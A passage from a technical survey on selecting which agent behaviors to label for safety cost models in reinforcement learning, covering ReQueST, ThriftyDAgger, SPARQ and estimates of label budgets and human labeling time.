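For an agent in training, the decision is a whole policy. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, measure a label's value by retraining the agent with it. They start from recorded behavior without rewards and may reveal the true reward in only B states. If S is the set of states labeled so far, the value of adding state s is

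$$\Delta(s\mid S)=P\big(\pi_{S\cup\{s\}}\big)-P\big(\pi_{S}\big)$$

Here π_S is the policy trained with the labels in S, and P is its expected return under the true reward. A greedy rule tries every unlabeled state, keeps the one with the largest gain and repeats.

The greedy rule came close to the best possible choice in small test environments. It takes fewer than 1,000 policy evaluations to choose 25 of 50 states, while checking every combination would take about 10¹⁴, or roughly 120,000 years at 2,000 evaluations a minute (the paper's estimate is a million years).

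The best sets of labels included states on high-return paths and, where movement was partly random, states from which the agent could get back onto such a path. They also included traps and other penalty states, even when the budget was small. The value of labeling penalty states probably depends on how the training program fills in missing rewards. If it uses zero, the agent treats an unlabeled trap like empty floor, so labeling the trap is urgent. If it used the lowest possible reward instead, the agent would tend to avoid everything unlabeled, and labels on safe states would matter more.

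Chaudhari and colleagues also tested rules that need less computation because they don't evaluate policies, and no rule did best in every environment. In CliffWalk, where falling off a cliff carries a heavy penalty, they labeled 30% of the states. Sampling states by how often the current policy visited them led to an average return of −93, compared with −1,275 for uniform sampling. In TwoRooms, where the agent must pass through a rarely visited bottleneck, uniform sampling did better, with a return of 0.5 compared with about 0.1 for the other rules.

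The greedy rule's main weakness is that it needs an evaluator that already knows every policy's true return. Without a known cost function, researchers would have to run each candidate policy and have people judge the result. This could take more labels than the rule saves and cause the harm the labels are meant to prevent.

### ReQueST: judging behavior that never happened

*ReQueST* (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization) avoids that danger by inventing the behavior it asks about. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, define the ideal query as the one that most improves the agent's performance where it will eventually operate. They can't compute this, partly because they don't assume that the designer knows that environment. They use four simpler selection rules instead, and the method works as follows:

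1. The program trains a generative model on recorded behavior. The model can produce plausible starting states and predict what follows each action.
2. For each selection rule, the program searches for an imaginary trajectory with a high score.
3. The labeler marks every step of these trajectories "good", "unsafe" or "neutral".
4. The program retrains an ensemble of four classifiers on all the labels. Multiplying their average class probabilities by fixed rewards gives a reward model. In one task, "good" was worth 1, "neutral" 0 and "unsafe" −10.
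5. When the labeler is satisfied with the reward model, the agent uses it to plan its actions in the real environment.

Unlike SABRE, ReQueST can collect labels for states the agent has never visited, so a person can label a car leaving the road before this has ever happened.

The search in step 2 balances a trajectory's usefulness against its realism:

$$\tau_{\text{query}}=\arg\max_{\tau}\ J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

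J is the selection rule's score for trajectory τ, and p(τ) is the trajectory's likelihood under the generative model. A large λ keeps queries realistic. When λ is zero, the search can produce trajectories that are impossible or that the labeler can't understand.

The four rules are meant to find different errors. The table shows what each produced in Car Racing, a video game in which the agent must stay on the road.

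| Rule | What it should expose | Typical query in Car Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Highest ensemble uncertainty | Cases where a label is likely to change the model | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Highest predicted reward | Bad behavior that the model rates as good | The car follows the road and takes a turn |
| Lowest predicted reward | Gaps or errors in what the model treats as unsafe | The car leaves the road as fast as possible |
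| Novelty | Behavior far from anything labeled so far | The car stands still |

The uncertainty score averages how far each classifier's prediction is from the ensemble's mean, measured by KL divergence. This is algebraically the same as the mutual information score from the previous section. The novelty rule uses distances between states instead of counting how often similar states have appeared.

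The highest-reward rule can catch errors that all four classifiers share, because it selects by predicted reward, not disagreement. In a navigation task where the agent had to reach a goal region and avoid a trap, the first labeled examples led the reward model to treat moving up and to the right as good, even beyond the goal. The first highest-reward queries therefore came from the upper right corner, where "neutral" labels corrected the error.

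The lowest-reward rule targets harm most directly, but it selects behaviors the model already rates as probably dangerous. Reddy and colleagues include it because unsafe examples are otherwise scarce in the training data, and they don't consider it an approximation of the value of information.

### How ReQueST performed

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users in three domains, with three random seeds each:

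- **Handwritten digits.** The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, and the test only 0 to 4.
- **Navigation.** The agent started far from the trap in training but close to it in the test.
- **Car Racing.** The agent saw the road from above as an image, and the training and test environments were the same.

The two main baselines could collect labels only on behavior that occurred in the training environment. One followed the policy that scored highest under the current reward model, and the other acted at random. ReQueST's final performance was at least twice as good as theirs. In navigation, its reward model detected every unsafe state and its agent never entered the trap, while the baselines detected no unsafe states and their agents failed 75% of the time.

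The large gap in navigation reflects which states each method could ask about more than how it chose among them. The baselines' agents rarely came near the trap in training, so they could almost never ask about it, while ReQueST could ask about any position on the map. In the digit task, ReQueST's generative model had been trained on all ten digits, including those missing from the training environment. When the test conditions matched training in these two domains, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse.

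In a fairer test of the selection rules, the baseline used the same generative model but sampled its queries at random. ReQueST still learned faster on the digits and in navigation, and did significantly better in Car Racing. Selecting the queries therefore helped beyond the benefit of generating them.

Reddy and colleagues also removed the rules one at a time. The usefulness of each depended on the domain and on how many labels the model already had:

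- On the digits, where they used only uncertainty and novelty, removing uncertainty hurt. Removing novelty hurt at first but helped later, because its queries had become repetitive.
- In navigation, only the removal of uncertainty hurt.
- In Car Racing, removing the lowest-reward rule hurt most, because the agent rarely left the road unless a query deliberately looked for it.

The best level of realism also varied between tasks. Navigation required λ at zero, so that a query could jump straight to the trap, while the most realistic setting worked best in Car Racing.

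### ReQueST with human raters

Human labelers, unlike simulated users, can only label imaginary scenes they recognize. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with paid contractors in a three-dimensional arena. The agent saw low-resolution images from its own viewpoint and had to collect up to three apples. In one version, it could fall off the edge. In another, the distance between two blocks determined its reward signal, and it had to avoid touching them because moving them could corrupt the signal.

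Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arenas while trying to stay safe, and their recordings trained the generative model. Human raters watched short clips generated by the model and drew a curve for each, showing how good or bad every moment was. They spent eight hours on 500 clips made from random actions, then two hours on 200 clips chosen for the highest or lowest predicted reward. Rahtz and colleagues left out the uncertainty and novelty rules.

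In the arena with the edge, ReQueST reduced falls during training by a factor of 3 to 20, compared with a standard reinforcement learning agent. The standard agent received the true reward but still fell over 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge, even in the best case. All the falls in ReQueST's training happened because contractors made mistakes while exploring. However, the ReQueST agent was less capable. It ate two apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three.

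When Rahtz and colleagues removed every exploration recording that contained a violation and repeated the training, the final agent's safety didn't change significantly. Although the generative model's training data contained no falls, the raters could teach the agent to avoid the edge by giving the lowest rating as soon as it got too close.

This method relies on the agent visibly approaching danger before it causes harm. The paper's counterexample is a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, where the change from safe to unsafe is almost instantaneous. A generative model trained without examples of falling cups might not produce a useful clip of one.

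Poor image quality was another limitation. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes degraded into patches of color. Raters were instructed to give zero to clips too blurry to understand, the same rating as for an ordinary view with no apple. This is risky for safety labels because the reward model learns to treat unreadable scenes as neutral. An "I can't tell" option would keep such clips from counting as evidence of safety.

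The experiment shows that people can give useful feedback on synthesized behavior if they can recognize the danger in it. It doesn't show how much the selection rules helped, because it never compared the 200 selected clips with 200 additional random ones. The agent's performance also leveled off after about 250 of the 700 clips had been rated.

### ThriftyDAgger: asking for help within a budget

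Another approach is to have a person step in before the harm happens. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) trains a robot to imitate a human operator and to request help when a state is unfamiliar or success looks unlikely. The person then takes control and shows the robot what to do, so the robot gets examples of good actions instead of labels on its own behavior.

ThriftyDAgger measures novelty by the variance of the actions that an ensemble of policies proposes. It measures risk with a separate network:

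$$\mathrm{Risk}(s,a)=1-\hat Q(s,a)$$

Q̂ estimates the probability that the robot will complete the task after taking action a in state s, with a discount for later success. The robot asks for help if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold.

The thresholds depend on a budget, α, which is the share of time steps at which the robot should ask for help. If α is 1%, the program sets each threshold at the 99th percentile of the values in states the robot has already visited. The budget applies to novelty and risk separately, so the total can be nearly twice α. In a simulated task where a robot had to thread a ring over a peg, it asked for help because of novelty in 1.15% of time steps and because of risk in 0.79%.

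The budget limits how often the robot asks for help, but not how long the person stays in control. The person hands back control only when the robot's proposed action is close to their own and the risk is below its median. In the ring task, the person performed about 44 actions per successful training episode, compared with 20 under HG-DAgger, an older method in which the person decides when to step in. The longer interventions may have helped the robot learn. After training, it succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. Without either the novelty test or the risk test, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 49.

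In the user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. Between requests for help, they played a card-matching memory game. With SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, a robot requests help when its action is predicted to differ too much from the human's. With HG-DAgger, participants had to watch all three robots, so they couldn't play the game. The table shows averages per session.

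| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |

Participants using ThriftyDAgger intervened less and got more done, both with the robots and in the game. The sample was small, but the differences in completed tasks were large compared with the standard deviations of about 2.

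A labeling project could set its thresholds by percentile too, which, unlike novelty sampling's fixed threshold, would keep the number of queries roughly in line with the labelers' time. But the risk score would have to change, because it measures only the chance of failing the task, not how much harm the failure would do. For example, it doesn't distinguish between a robot dropping the ring on the table and dropping it on someone's foot.

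### When the model underestimates the harm

The main objection to these rules is that their estimates of harm usually come from the model the labels are supposed to correct. Suppose the cost model estimates a 0.01% chance of hitting the cyclist when the true chance is 2%. The estimated expected cost is then 0.1 instead of 20. Because this is below the cone's 0.5, the labeler sees the cone instead of the cyclist.

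Uncertainty sampling also depends on the model's probabilities, but here high stakes magnify small errors in them. If L is 1,000, an error of 0.001 in q changes the expected cost by 1, twice the cone's total. Such errors are hard to detect from labels. Even if labelers have approved 100 similar passes and rejected none, the true rejection rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, which would make the expected cost 30.

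Hoque and colleagues point out that a risk estimate used only to request help needn't be very accurate, as long as it separates risky states from the rest. This is reasonable for moderate errors, but it doesn't help with the cyclist, whom the model has put in the wrong group. Their novelty test is a stronger safeguard because an unfamiliar state triggers a request even if its estimated risk is low. The risk score therefore decides only in states similar to the training data. But the test relies on ensemble disagreement, so it misses unfamiliar states in which all the policies propose the same action.

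ReQueST's highest-reward rule helps even when the model predicts no danger. If the task reward and the safety cost are separate, the equivalent rule would query behavior with high reward and low predicted cost, because the agent is most likely to exploit the model's mistakes there. However, many of the labels would only confirm good behavior, and the rule would overlook low-reward behavior that the model wrongly predicts is safe.

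Hughes and colleagues found that their original classifier, which fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each damage level, could be overconfident about unusual readings. They replaced it with one that learns only the boundaries between levels and stays uncertain far from the labeled data, so unusual readings get a high inspection value. On the synthetic data, this prevented the late decline in decision quality and required fewer inspections. They also tried training the original classifier on unlabeled data as well as labeled data. That worked on the synthetic data but led to worse decisions on the bridge data, which didn't match the classifier's assumptions.

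Finally, a designer could set a minimum value for q in situations where a mistake would be catastrophic. If the program assigned every close pass of a cyclist at least a 1% chance of a collision, the expected cost would be at least 10, and the cyclist would outrank the cone whatever the cost model predicted. However, many labels would go to ordinary, safe passes, and the designer would have to anticipate the danger.

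## What a label budget counts

Every extra query, including those on ordinary passes of a cyclist, uses up part of a label budget. Published budgets are hard to compare because researchers measure them in four ways:

- how many trajectories the labeler sees
- how many separate verdicts the labeler gives
- how much behavior the labeler watches
- how much of a person's time the process takes, including any waiting

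### From trajectories to hours

Chirra and colleagues report how many trajectories their script judged in each task and the lengths of the episodes and segments. The table converts these figures into labeling time for six tasks. The columns marked with an asterisk are calculated from these figures and are not results from the paper. They assume that 1,000 steps take 30 seconds to watch and each verdict takes another two seconds.

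| Task | Trajectories shown | Steps per trajectory | Labels per trajectory* | Total labels* | Hours watching* | Hours answering* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked Swimmer | 647 | 1,000 | 1 | 647 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| Point Circle | 890 | 500 | 1 | 890 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| Biased Pendulum | 3,939 | 1,000 | 1 | 3,939 | 33 | 2.2 |
| Lane Change (driving) | 3,511 | 100 | 100 | 351,000 | 2.9 | 195 |
| Car Push | 3,368 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.4 million | 28 | 1,870 |
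| Point Goal | 7,892 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.9 million | 66 | 4,380 |

Some episodes end early, for example when a car crashes, so a few of these totals are too high. The differences between tasks are much larger than that error. Biased Pendulum and Car Push have similar trajectory counts, but Car Push needs about 850 times as many labels because the script judged every step. A person labeling Point Goal this way would need about 4,400 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

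The assumed speeds are close to those of real users in a car-racing game. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* that an episode of the game lasted about 30 seconds and that labeling one state took 1.66 seconds on average. At that rate, Point Goal would still take about 3,600 hours.

A sensible project would give the labeler a better interface. For example, the labeler could watch each recording and mark only where a collision starts and ends, leaving every other step labeled "safe" by default. At 20 seconds per recording, Point Goal would take about 110 hours, and the cost model would get the same 7.9 million labels for one-fortieth of the work. The drawback is that if the labeler stopped paying attention for a moment, an entire collision would be labeled "safe".

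Low and colleagues use "labeled trajectory" for something in between. In their experiments, a script gave a verdict every 20 steps, or every 5 in the shorter running tasks. Hopper episodes last 1,000 steps, so their cap of 1,000 trajectories allows up to 50,000 verdicts on that task. Violations are irreversible in their setup, so a person could give the same information with one answer per trajectory by naming the first checkpoint where it was unacceptable, if any. That answer has 51 possible values instead of two, because there are 50 checkpoints and the trajectory may have no violation.

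Their count also leaves out the labels in the existing dataset they used to pretrain the cost models of both TraCeS and RLSF. The TraCeS model was already 89% to 97% accurate on held-out trajectories when the agent started learning. A project with a new robot might have no such dataset and would then have to pay for those labels too.

### Fewer queries, but not much less time

Different kinds of queries take different amounts of time. Kazantzidis and colleagues compared their own method, DROPJ, with ReQueST. ReQueST asks people to label every state of an imaginary clip, while DROPJ asks them to compare two clips and say whether safety was the reason for their choice. The table shows what each method's best model required.

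| Method | Queries | Seconds per query | Minutes answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 3,675 state labels | 1.66 | 102 |
| DROPJ | 500 comparisons | 7.88 | 66 |

ReQueST used more than seven times as many queries but only about one and a half times as much answering time.

Waiting time made a bigger difference, because ReQueST took more than three minutes to compute each 50-step clip, which added about four hours for the 75 clips in this experiment. For DROPJ, a person spent five minutes driving in a learned simulator, and the program then picked clips at random from those drives. Kazantzidis and colleagues briefly tried other ways of picking the clips and found no significant advantage.

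Computing time matters less if the labeler can do something else in the meantime. But ReQueST retrains its model on each set of answers before it generates new clips, so it can't prepare all its queries overnight. Larger batches would reduce waiting time, though the later queries in each batch would come from an outdated model.

### Coarser labels and fewer trajectories

A method can reduce labeling by asking about longer stretches of behavior or by showing fewer trajectories. The number of labels is

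$$\text{labels}=G\times s\times m$$

where G is the number of trajectories the agent produces, s is the share the labeler sees, and m is the number of labels per trajectory. A selection rule reduces s, while coarser labels reduce m.

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 trajectories in Point Circle. With the same assumed speeds as before, the possible combinations are:

| | All 10,000 trajectories | 890 selected trajectories |
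|---|---|---|
| One label per step | 5 million labels, 2,800 hours | 445,000 labels, 250 hours |
| One label per trajectory | 10,000 labels, 47 hours | 890 labels, 4 hours |

Most of the reduction from 5 million labels to 890 comes from coarser labels. They cut the number of labels by a factor of 500 but the hours by a factor of only about 60, because a person still has to watch each trajectory. Selection cuts both by a factor of 11.

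The table assumes that 890 trajectories would be enough with either kind of label. But coarse labels give the cost model less information, and in some tasks they aren't good enough. When Chirra and colleagues tried them in Point Goal, the cost model overestimated costs much more than in Point Circle, and the agent performed significantly worse.

Several agents can also share the same labels if they use the same cost model. Chirra and colleagues trained a cost model with the simple Point robot and then used it to train Doggo, a robot that is harder to control, without collecting new labels. They left readings about the robot's own body out of the cost model so that it would work for both robots. On the circle task, Doggo averaged a return of 2.00, compared with 2.69 when trained on the true cost, and violated the limit less often. On the goal task, it averaged 1.20, compared with 1.45. Each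 average covers only three runs. Using the same labels for two robots halves the number of labels per agent without changing the selection rule.

RLSF's comparison with its two main baselines doesn't isolate any of these savings. RLSF used feedback on thousands of trajectories and the baselines on the order of ten thousand, but the baselines also learn differently. The results don't show how RLSF would have done with every trajectory labeled, or how the baselines would have done with only the selected ones.

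A fair test of selection rules changes only the rule and keeps the cost model, policy training, unit of query and number of labels the same. The comparison of novelty, entropy and random selection at about 2,000 queries comes close, although novelty sampling also determined when queries were made.

### Labels needed for the same result

An equal-budget comparison shows which rule does better with that budget, not how many labels it saves. To find the saving, we need to know how many labels each rule takes to reach the same result. For a rule A, let R_A(B) be the final policy's return after training with B labels, and v_A(B) its true violation rate. The number of labels the rule needs is

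$$N_A=\min\{B:\ R_A(B)\ge R^*\ \text{and}\ v_A(B)\le v^*\}$$

where R* and v* are the targets for return and violation rate. If random selection needs 1,000 labels and rule A needs 400, the rule is 2.5 times as label-efficient for those targets. The length of training should also be the same in every run. Otherwise, an agent that has had more labels may be better simply because it has practiced longer.

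Which method needs fewer labels can depend on the safety target. Low and colleagues compared TraCeS and RLSF on PointCircle2, where an acceptable policy has an average cost of at most 25. TraCeS used 3,000 labeled trajectories and RLSF about 3,400. Both earned an average reward of 39.9, but TraCeS had an average cost of 22.2 and RLSF 2.6. TraCeS therefore met the limit with fewer labels, but only RLSF would have met a target of an average cost below 5. RLSF had an advantage because it knew the true cost limit and TraCeS did not.

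Finding N_A requires runs with several budgets, which together give a budget curve. Three of Low and colleagues' experiments provide a rough one for TraCeS on PointCircle2:

| Labeled trajectories | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39.5 | 22.1 |
| 3,000 | 39.9 | 22.2 |
| 5,465 | 41.1 | 19.8 |

The last 4,465 trajectories raised the reward by only 4%. On Walker2d, a similar increase in the budget raised it by a third. But there is no matching curve for random selection, so we can't tell from these figures how many labels the selection rule saved.

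Other experiments test only one label budget. Li and colleagues limited every method to 20,000 scripted queries in their robot and driving simulations. If all of these were comparisons, people working as fast as DROPJ's users would need about 44 hours to answer them. A budget this large could hide differences between selection rules, because even an inefficient rule may have enough labels to do well.

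A rule's label count also depends on the experimental setup. When Low and colleagues reran RLSF, the number of trajectories selected for labeling rose from about 1,900 to 6,700 on Hopper and from 4,200 to 15,200 on Walker2d, but barely changed on HalfCheetah. The reruns used a different cost limit, more labels per trajectory and a pretrained cost model. They also drew candidates from separate evaluation runs, so RLSF needed additional simulation that its label count doesn't include.

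Averages can be misleading when some runs never reach the target. Suppose five runs of a rule differ only in their random seeds. Three reach the target after 400, 450 and 500 labels, and the other two haven't reached it after 1,000. The successful runs average 450 labels, but a project using this rule would have a substantial chance of using 1,000 labels and getting an unsafe agent. Reporting the median of all five runs, 500, together with the two failures describes the rule more accurately.

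Tuning uses labels too. If random selection needs 1,000 labels and a selection rule needs 500, a designer who tries four settings of the rule may use 2,000, twice as many as random selection. The designer can reuse some labels across trials, because a verdict on a recording stays valid until the safety standard changes. Tuning can also save labels overall if the same settings work for many later agents. Experiments with scripted labelers rarely reveal how many labels tuning uses, because trying another setting takes no human time.

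Finally, the total should include labels for checking the result. *Certified Safety Curation* uses comparisons for training and separate safe/unsafe labels for calibration. The calibration labels come from trajectories drawn uniformly at random, because its statistical guarantee depends on this. A good selection rule can therefore reduce the number of training comparisons, but it can't be used to pick the calibration trajectories.

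### 545 queries, or 18 hours

In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) use a simulation to measure how many queries different rules need to reach the same target. They study assistive robots, such as exoskeletons, that must adapt to each user's preferences. In each query, the user tries a new control setting and says whether the result is better than the previous one. The program learns how settings affect the user and which effects the user prefers.

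Their selection rule looks for settings whose results would help the program predict close choices. It works as follows:

1. The program collects a set of settings that the user might find about as good as the current one.
2. For each candidate query, it predicts the possible effects on the user and the possible answers.
3. It works out how much each outcome would reduce its uncertainty about the whole set from step 1.
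4. It picks the query with the largest expected reduction.

The program therefore scores a query by what it reveals about other settings as well as the one the user tries. Park and Collins compared this rule with random selection and with the mutual information score, applied here to the user's preferences. They simulated 30 users and counted the queries needed to bring prediction errors down to 10%. The hours in the table are based on their assumption of two minutes per query.

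| Rule | Queries | Hours per user |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | 31.9 |
| Mutual information | 563 | 18.8 |
| Boundary-seeking | 413 | 13.8 |

The boundary-seeking rule needed 545 fewer queries than random selection, a saving that Park and Collins convert to 18.2 hours. Selecting queries by mutual information achieved nearly three-quarters of that saving.

The hours saved depend heavily on how long each query takes. Two minutes per query is plausible when a person has to walk in an exoskeleton. If a query took 1.66 seconds, like a state label in the racing game, skipping 545 of them would save only 15 minutes, and setting up the selection rule could easily take longer than that.

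The number of queries needed also depends on how accurate the predictions have to be. The boundary-seeking rule took 413 queries to reach the 10% error target on a test set in which many choices are nearly tied, but only about 50 to reach it on an easier set without the closest choices. So nearly nine-tenths of its queries went toward getting close choices right. For safety labels, those extra queries might be worthwhile near the edge of a cliff, but not where both options are comfortably safe.

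More accurate predictions didn't always lead to a better final setting. After 1,000 queries, the boundary-seeking rule and mutual information led to similarly good settings when the program could choose from the full range. The boundary-seeking rule did better when Park and Collins later restricted the available settings, as a hardware change might.

The experiment tested preference learning, not safety labeling, and involved no real users. A mistake on a nearly tied choice matters little in preference learning because both options are about equally good, whereas in safety labeling a small change in behavior near the boundary can turn a near miss into a collision. The result is good evidence that selection can more than halve the number of queries in a favorable setting, but the same ratio may not hold for a cost model.

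### Spreading queries over training

A labeling schedule determines how many queries the project makes in each round. In the earlier example of 2,000 queries over 300 rounds, a uniform schedule has about seven per round. A schedule proportional to 1/t starts with 318, ends with about one, and uses half the budget in the first 13 rounds. In RLSF, a round with 1,000-step episodes contains only about fifty trajectories, fewer than this schedule requires in the earliest rounds.

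The decreasing schedule did better in RLSF's comparison, probably because the cost model has the most to learn early on. But it leaves only about 130 queries for whatever the agent discovers in the last 100 rounds, while the uniform schedule leaves about 670.

A project can also choose what to label by a threshold, without capping the total. TraCeS requests labels for all trajectories whose predicted cost varies widely. On BallRun, it requested labels for about 2,600 trajectories, roughly a quarter of those the agent produced. On CarRun, it requested about 8,800, or nearly nine in ten, so selection could save little labeling there. A simpler baseline by Low and colleagues used 6,000 on each task.

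Another option is to query a human only when learning stalls. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with SPARQ, a method that tracks an agent's return or its distance from the goal. SPARQ queries if performance has dropped by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. After each query, it waits for a cooldown period before querying again.

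SPARQ was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube. Each query replaced the robot's action with a correct one from a script.

| When the robot asks | Success rate | Share of nominal budget | Return after query costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |
| Always | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |

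SPARQ made half as many queries as always asking, but asking at random made slightly fewer than SPARQ and had a slightly higher return. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute this to the simplicity of the task, in which help is useful at almost any time. They still see an advantage in SPARQ's steadier rate of queries, since bursts could tire a human operator. No method came close to using the whole budget, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when queries are scarce.

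SPARQ's trigger would be risky for safety labels. If a car finds a faster but more dangerous way to overtake, its return rises, which doesn't trigger a query. A version for safety labels could instead make more queries after a sudden improvement, because the agent may have found a new shortcut.

### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop labeling when the budget runs out, but this doesn't show whether the cost model is good enough. Novelty sampling stops when the agent no longer does anything unfamiliar, while SABRE can stop when the surviving safety rules no longer disagree. Only SABRE's condition implies that the remaining predictions are correct, and only if its strict assumptions hold.

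SPARQ kept making occasional queries after the robot had mastered the task. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H propose stopping the queries once the success rate has stayed above a threshold for some time. Success rate is the wrong measure for a cost model, because an agent can complete every task and still drive dangerously.

A project could instead check whether new labels still change the cost model. It could set aside a fixed sample of recordings and compare the model's predictions on them before and after each batch of labels. If the predictions barely change over several batches, more labels chosen by the same rule will probably add little. However, the predictions may also be stable because the rule keeps choosing cases the model already predicts well.

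If a project can estimate the value of a label, as in the structural-damage example, it can stop querying when the best remaining query is worth less than it costs. But if its cost model underestimates a danger, the project would stop too early.

The labels should stay in use after querying ends. When Chirra and colleagues had the cost model keep only about the last two rounds of feedback, the agent became overly cautious. They suggest that the model lost what it had learned and flagged safe behavior as unsafe, and that the agent's caution then made these errors persist.

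A project should also be able to resume labeling after it stops, as long as the policy is still changing. It could hold back part of its budget, say 10%, to use if the agent's behavior shifts. With a budget of 2,000 labels, that would leave 200 for dangers that appear after the cost model seemed finished.

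## When the labelers are people

Unlike a scripted labeler, which answers every query instantly and by the same standard, a person takes longer over some clips than others, gets some wrong, and may have nothing to do while the agent trains. The human tests described so far (one annotator for TraCeS, paid raters for ReQueST, ten operators for ThriftyDAgger) show that people can do the work, but none compared how many hours of human labor a selection rule and random choice require.

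### Seconds per judgment

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues measured how long people must watch a game-playing agent before a program can take over from them. Two of the researchers oversaw agents learning the Atari games Pong, Space Invaders and Road Runner. They watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four hours and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one before it took effect. A classifier then learned to imitate their decisions and took over for the rest of training.

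The catastrophes were mostly simple. In Pong, for example, the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen. The classifier blocked every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, the classifier cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

Each observation in Pong took 0.8 seconds, so four hours covered about 18,000 observations. Only 120 of them were catastrophes, or one in 150. In general, if the classifier needs n examples of catastrophes, a share ρ of observations are catastrophic, and each observation takes t seconds, the human time is

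$$C=\frac{t\,n}{\rho}$$

Labeling takes more human time as catastrophes get rarer. Saunders and colleagues projected that a task with rarer catastrophes would take 110 days of human time, and that watching 100 million frames would take at least a year.

Selection could in principle save most of this labeling time, because nearly all of the 18,000 observations were uneventful. At 0.8 seconds each, judging the 120 catastrophes and 120 safe moments would take about three minutes, though a person would probably need longer for an isolated moment than for the next frame of a game they were already following. But the overseers in this experiment also had to prevent the catastrophes, so they couldn't skip anything. Selection is possible only when people judge behavior afterward, when the harm has already happened, at least in simulation.

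*Look Before You Leap* (2021) made catastrophes more common instead. People labeled the behavior of agents in simulated control tasks, where the only danger was hitting an obstacle. The experimenters sometimes started the agent next to the obstacle, and they hid the collision penalty from it so that it wouldn't quickly learn to stay away. Labeling took about three hours for each of two simpler tasks and five hours for Ant, a four-legged robot. At the reported 0.1 seconds per label, three hours is about 108,000 labels. Nobody can answer separate questions that fast, so the labelers probably watched a continuous stream and marked the exceptions.

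*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an online study in which people took much longer to classify a word as positive or negative. The table compares the study's estimate with the times from the safety experiments. Kazantzidis and colleagues' figures come from the car-racing game described earlier.

| Judgment | Source | Seconds | Judgments per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
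| Is the agent hitting the obstacle? | *Look Before You Leap* | 0.1 | 36,000 |
| Is this action in Pong catastrophic? | Saunders and colleagues | 0.8 | 4,500 |
| Is this driving state good, neutral or unsafe? | Kazantzidis and colleagues | 1.66 | 2,200 |
| Is this word positive or negative? | Martín-Urcelay and colleagues | 4.37 | 820 |
| Which of these two driving clips is better? | Kazantzidis and colleagues | 7.88 | 460 |

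The interfaces and labelers differed, so the table can't show which judgments are inherently harder. It does show that estimating human effort from a label count, without the time per label, could be off by a factor of nearly 80.

### When fewer queries take longer

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues tested how much time richer questions save. They recorded response times from 83 people who picked the most positive word from a list and labeled it, and from 63 people who ranked all the words in a list and marked where the negative ones began. Most participants did both tasks. Linear fits gave response times of 4.01 + 0.63k seconds for picking from k words and −0.32 + 4.41k seconds for ranking them.

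They then counted how many queries a classifier needed to reach 75% accuracy when an algorithm chose the words. Simulated annotators answered the queries using people's recorded ratings. Multiplying the two results gives the last column.

| Query | Seconds per query | Queries needed | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.37 | 1,310 | 95 |
| Pick one word of four and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 |
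| Rank four words | 17.3 | 191 | 55 |

Ranking cut the number of queries by 85% but the time by only 42%. Picking one word took more than twice as many queries as ranking but finished slightly sooner. Picking from ten words reduced the classifier's error more per query than picking from three, but less per second.

The best type of question could be different for driving, because a person can read four words at a glance but has to watch four clips one after another. If the same numbers of queries were enough for 30-second clips, labeling one clip at a time would take about 11 hours of viewing, picking one of four about 16 hours, and ranking four about 6 hours. Picking would be slower than labeling one at a time because the labeler watches four clips but labels only one.

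The same calculation applies to selection rules. Suppose a rule needs 1/k as many queries as random choice, each selected query takes r times as long to answer, and the project collects m times as many verdicts on each. The rule then reduces human time by a factor of

$$\frac{k}{r\,m}$$

The earlier rule needed 400 labels where random choice needed 1,000, so k is 2.5. If the selected clips take 1.5 times as long to label and each needs a second opinion, each clip takes three times as much human time. The factor is then 2.5/3, or 0.83, so the project uses more human time than random choice would.

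There is good reason to expect both r and m to exceed one, because uncertainty sampling selects behavior near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where people tend to be unsure too. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues found that human ratings of words and images for sentiment, beauty and apparent age changed roughly linearly with an item's distance from the classifier's boundary, with items near the boundary receiving middling scores. If people's verdicts are also split where their ratings are middling, an algorithm that queries near the boundary will collect less consistent labels than one that queries at random.

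Their selection algorithm reduces this problem by using the mutual information score, which gives a low rank to words that people find ambiguous, such as "table". But their time estimates depend only on the type of question and the length of the list, so the 95 minutes for single labels includes no extra time for borderline words.

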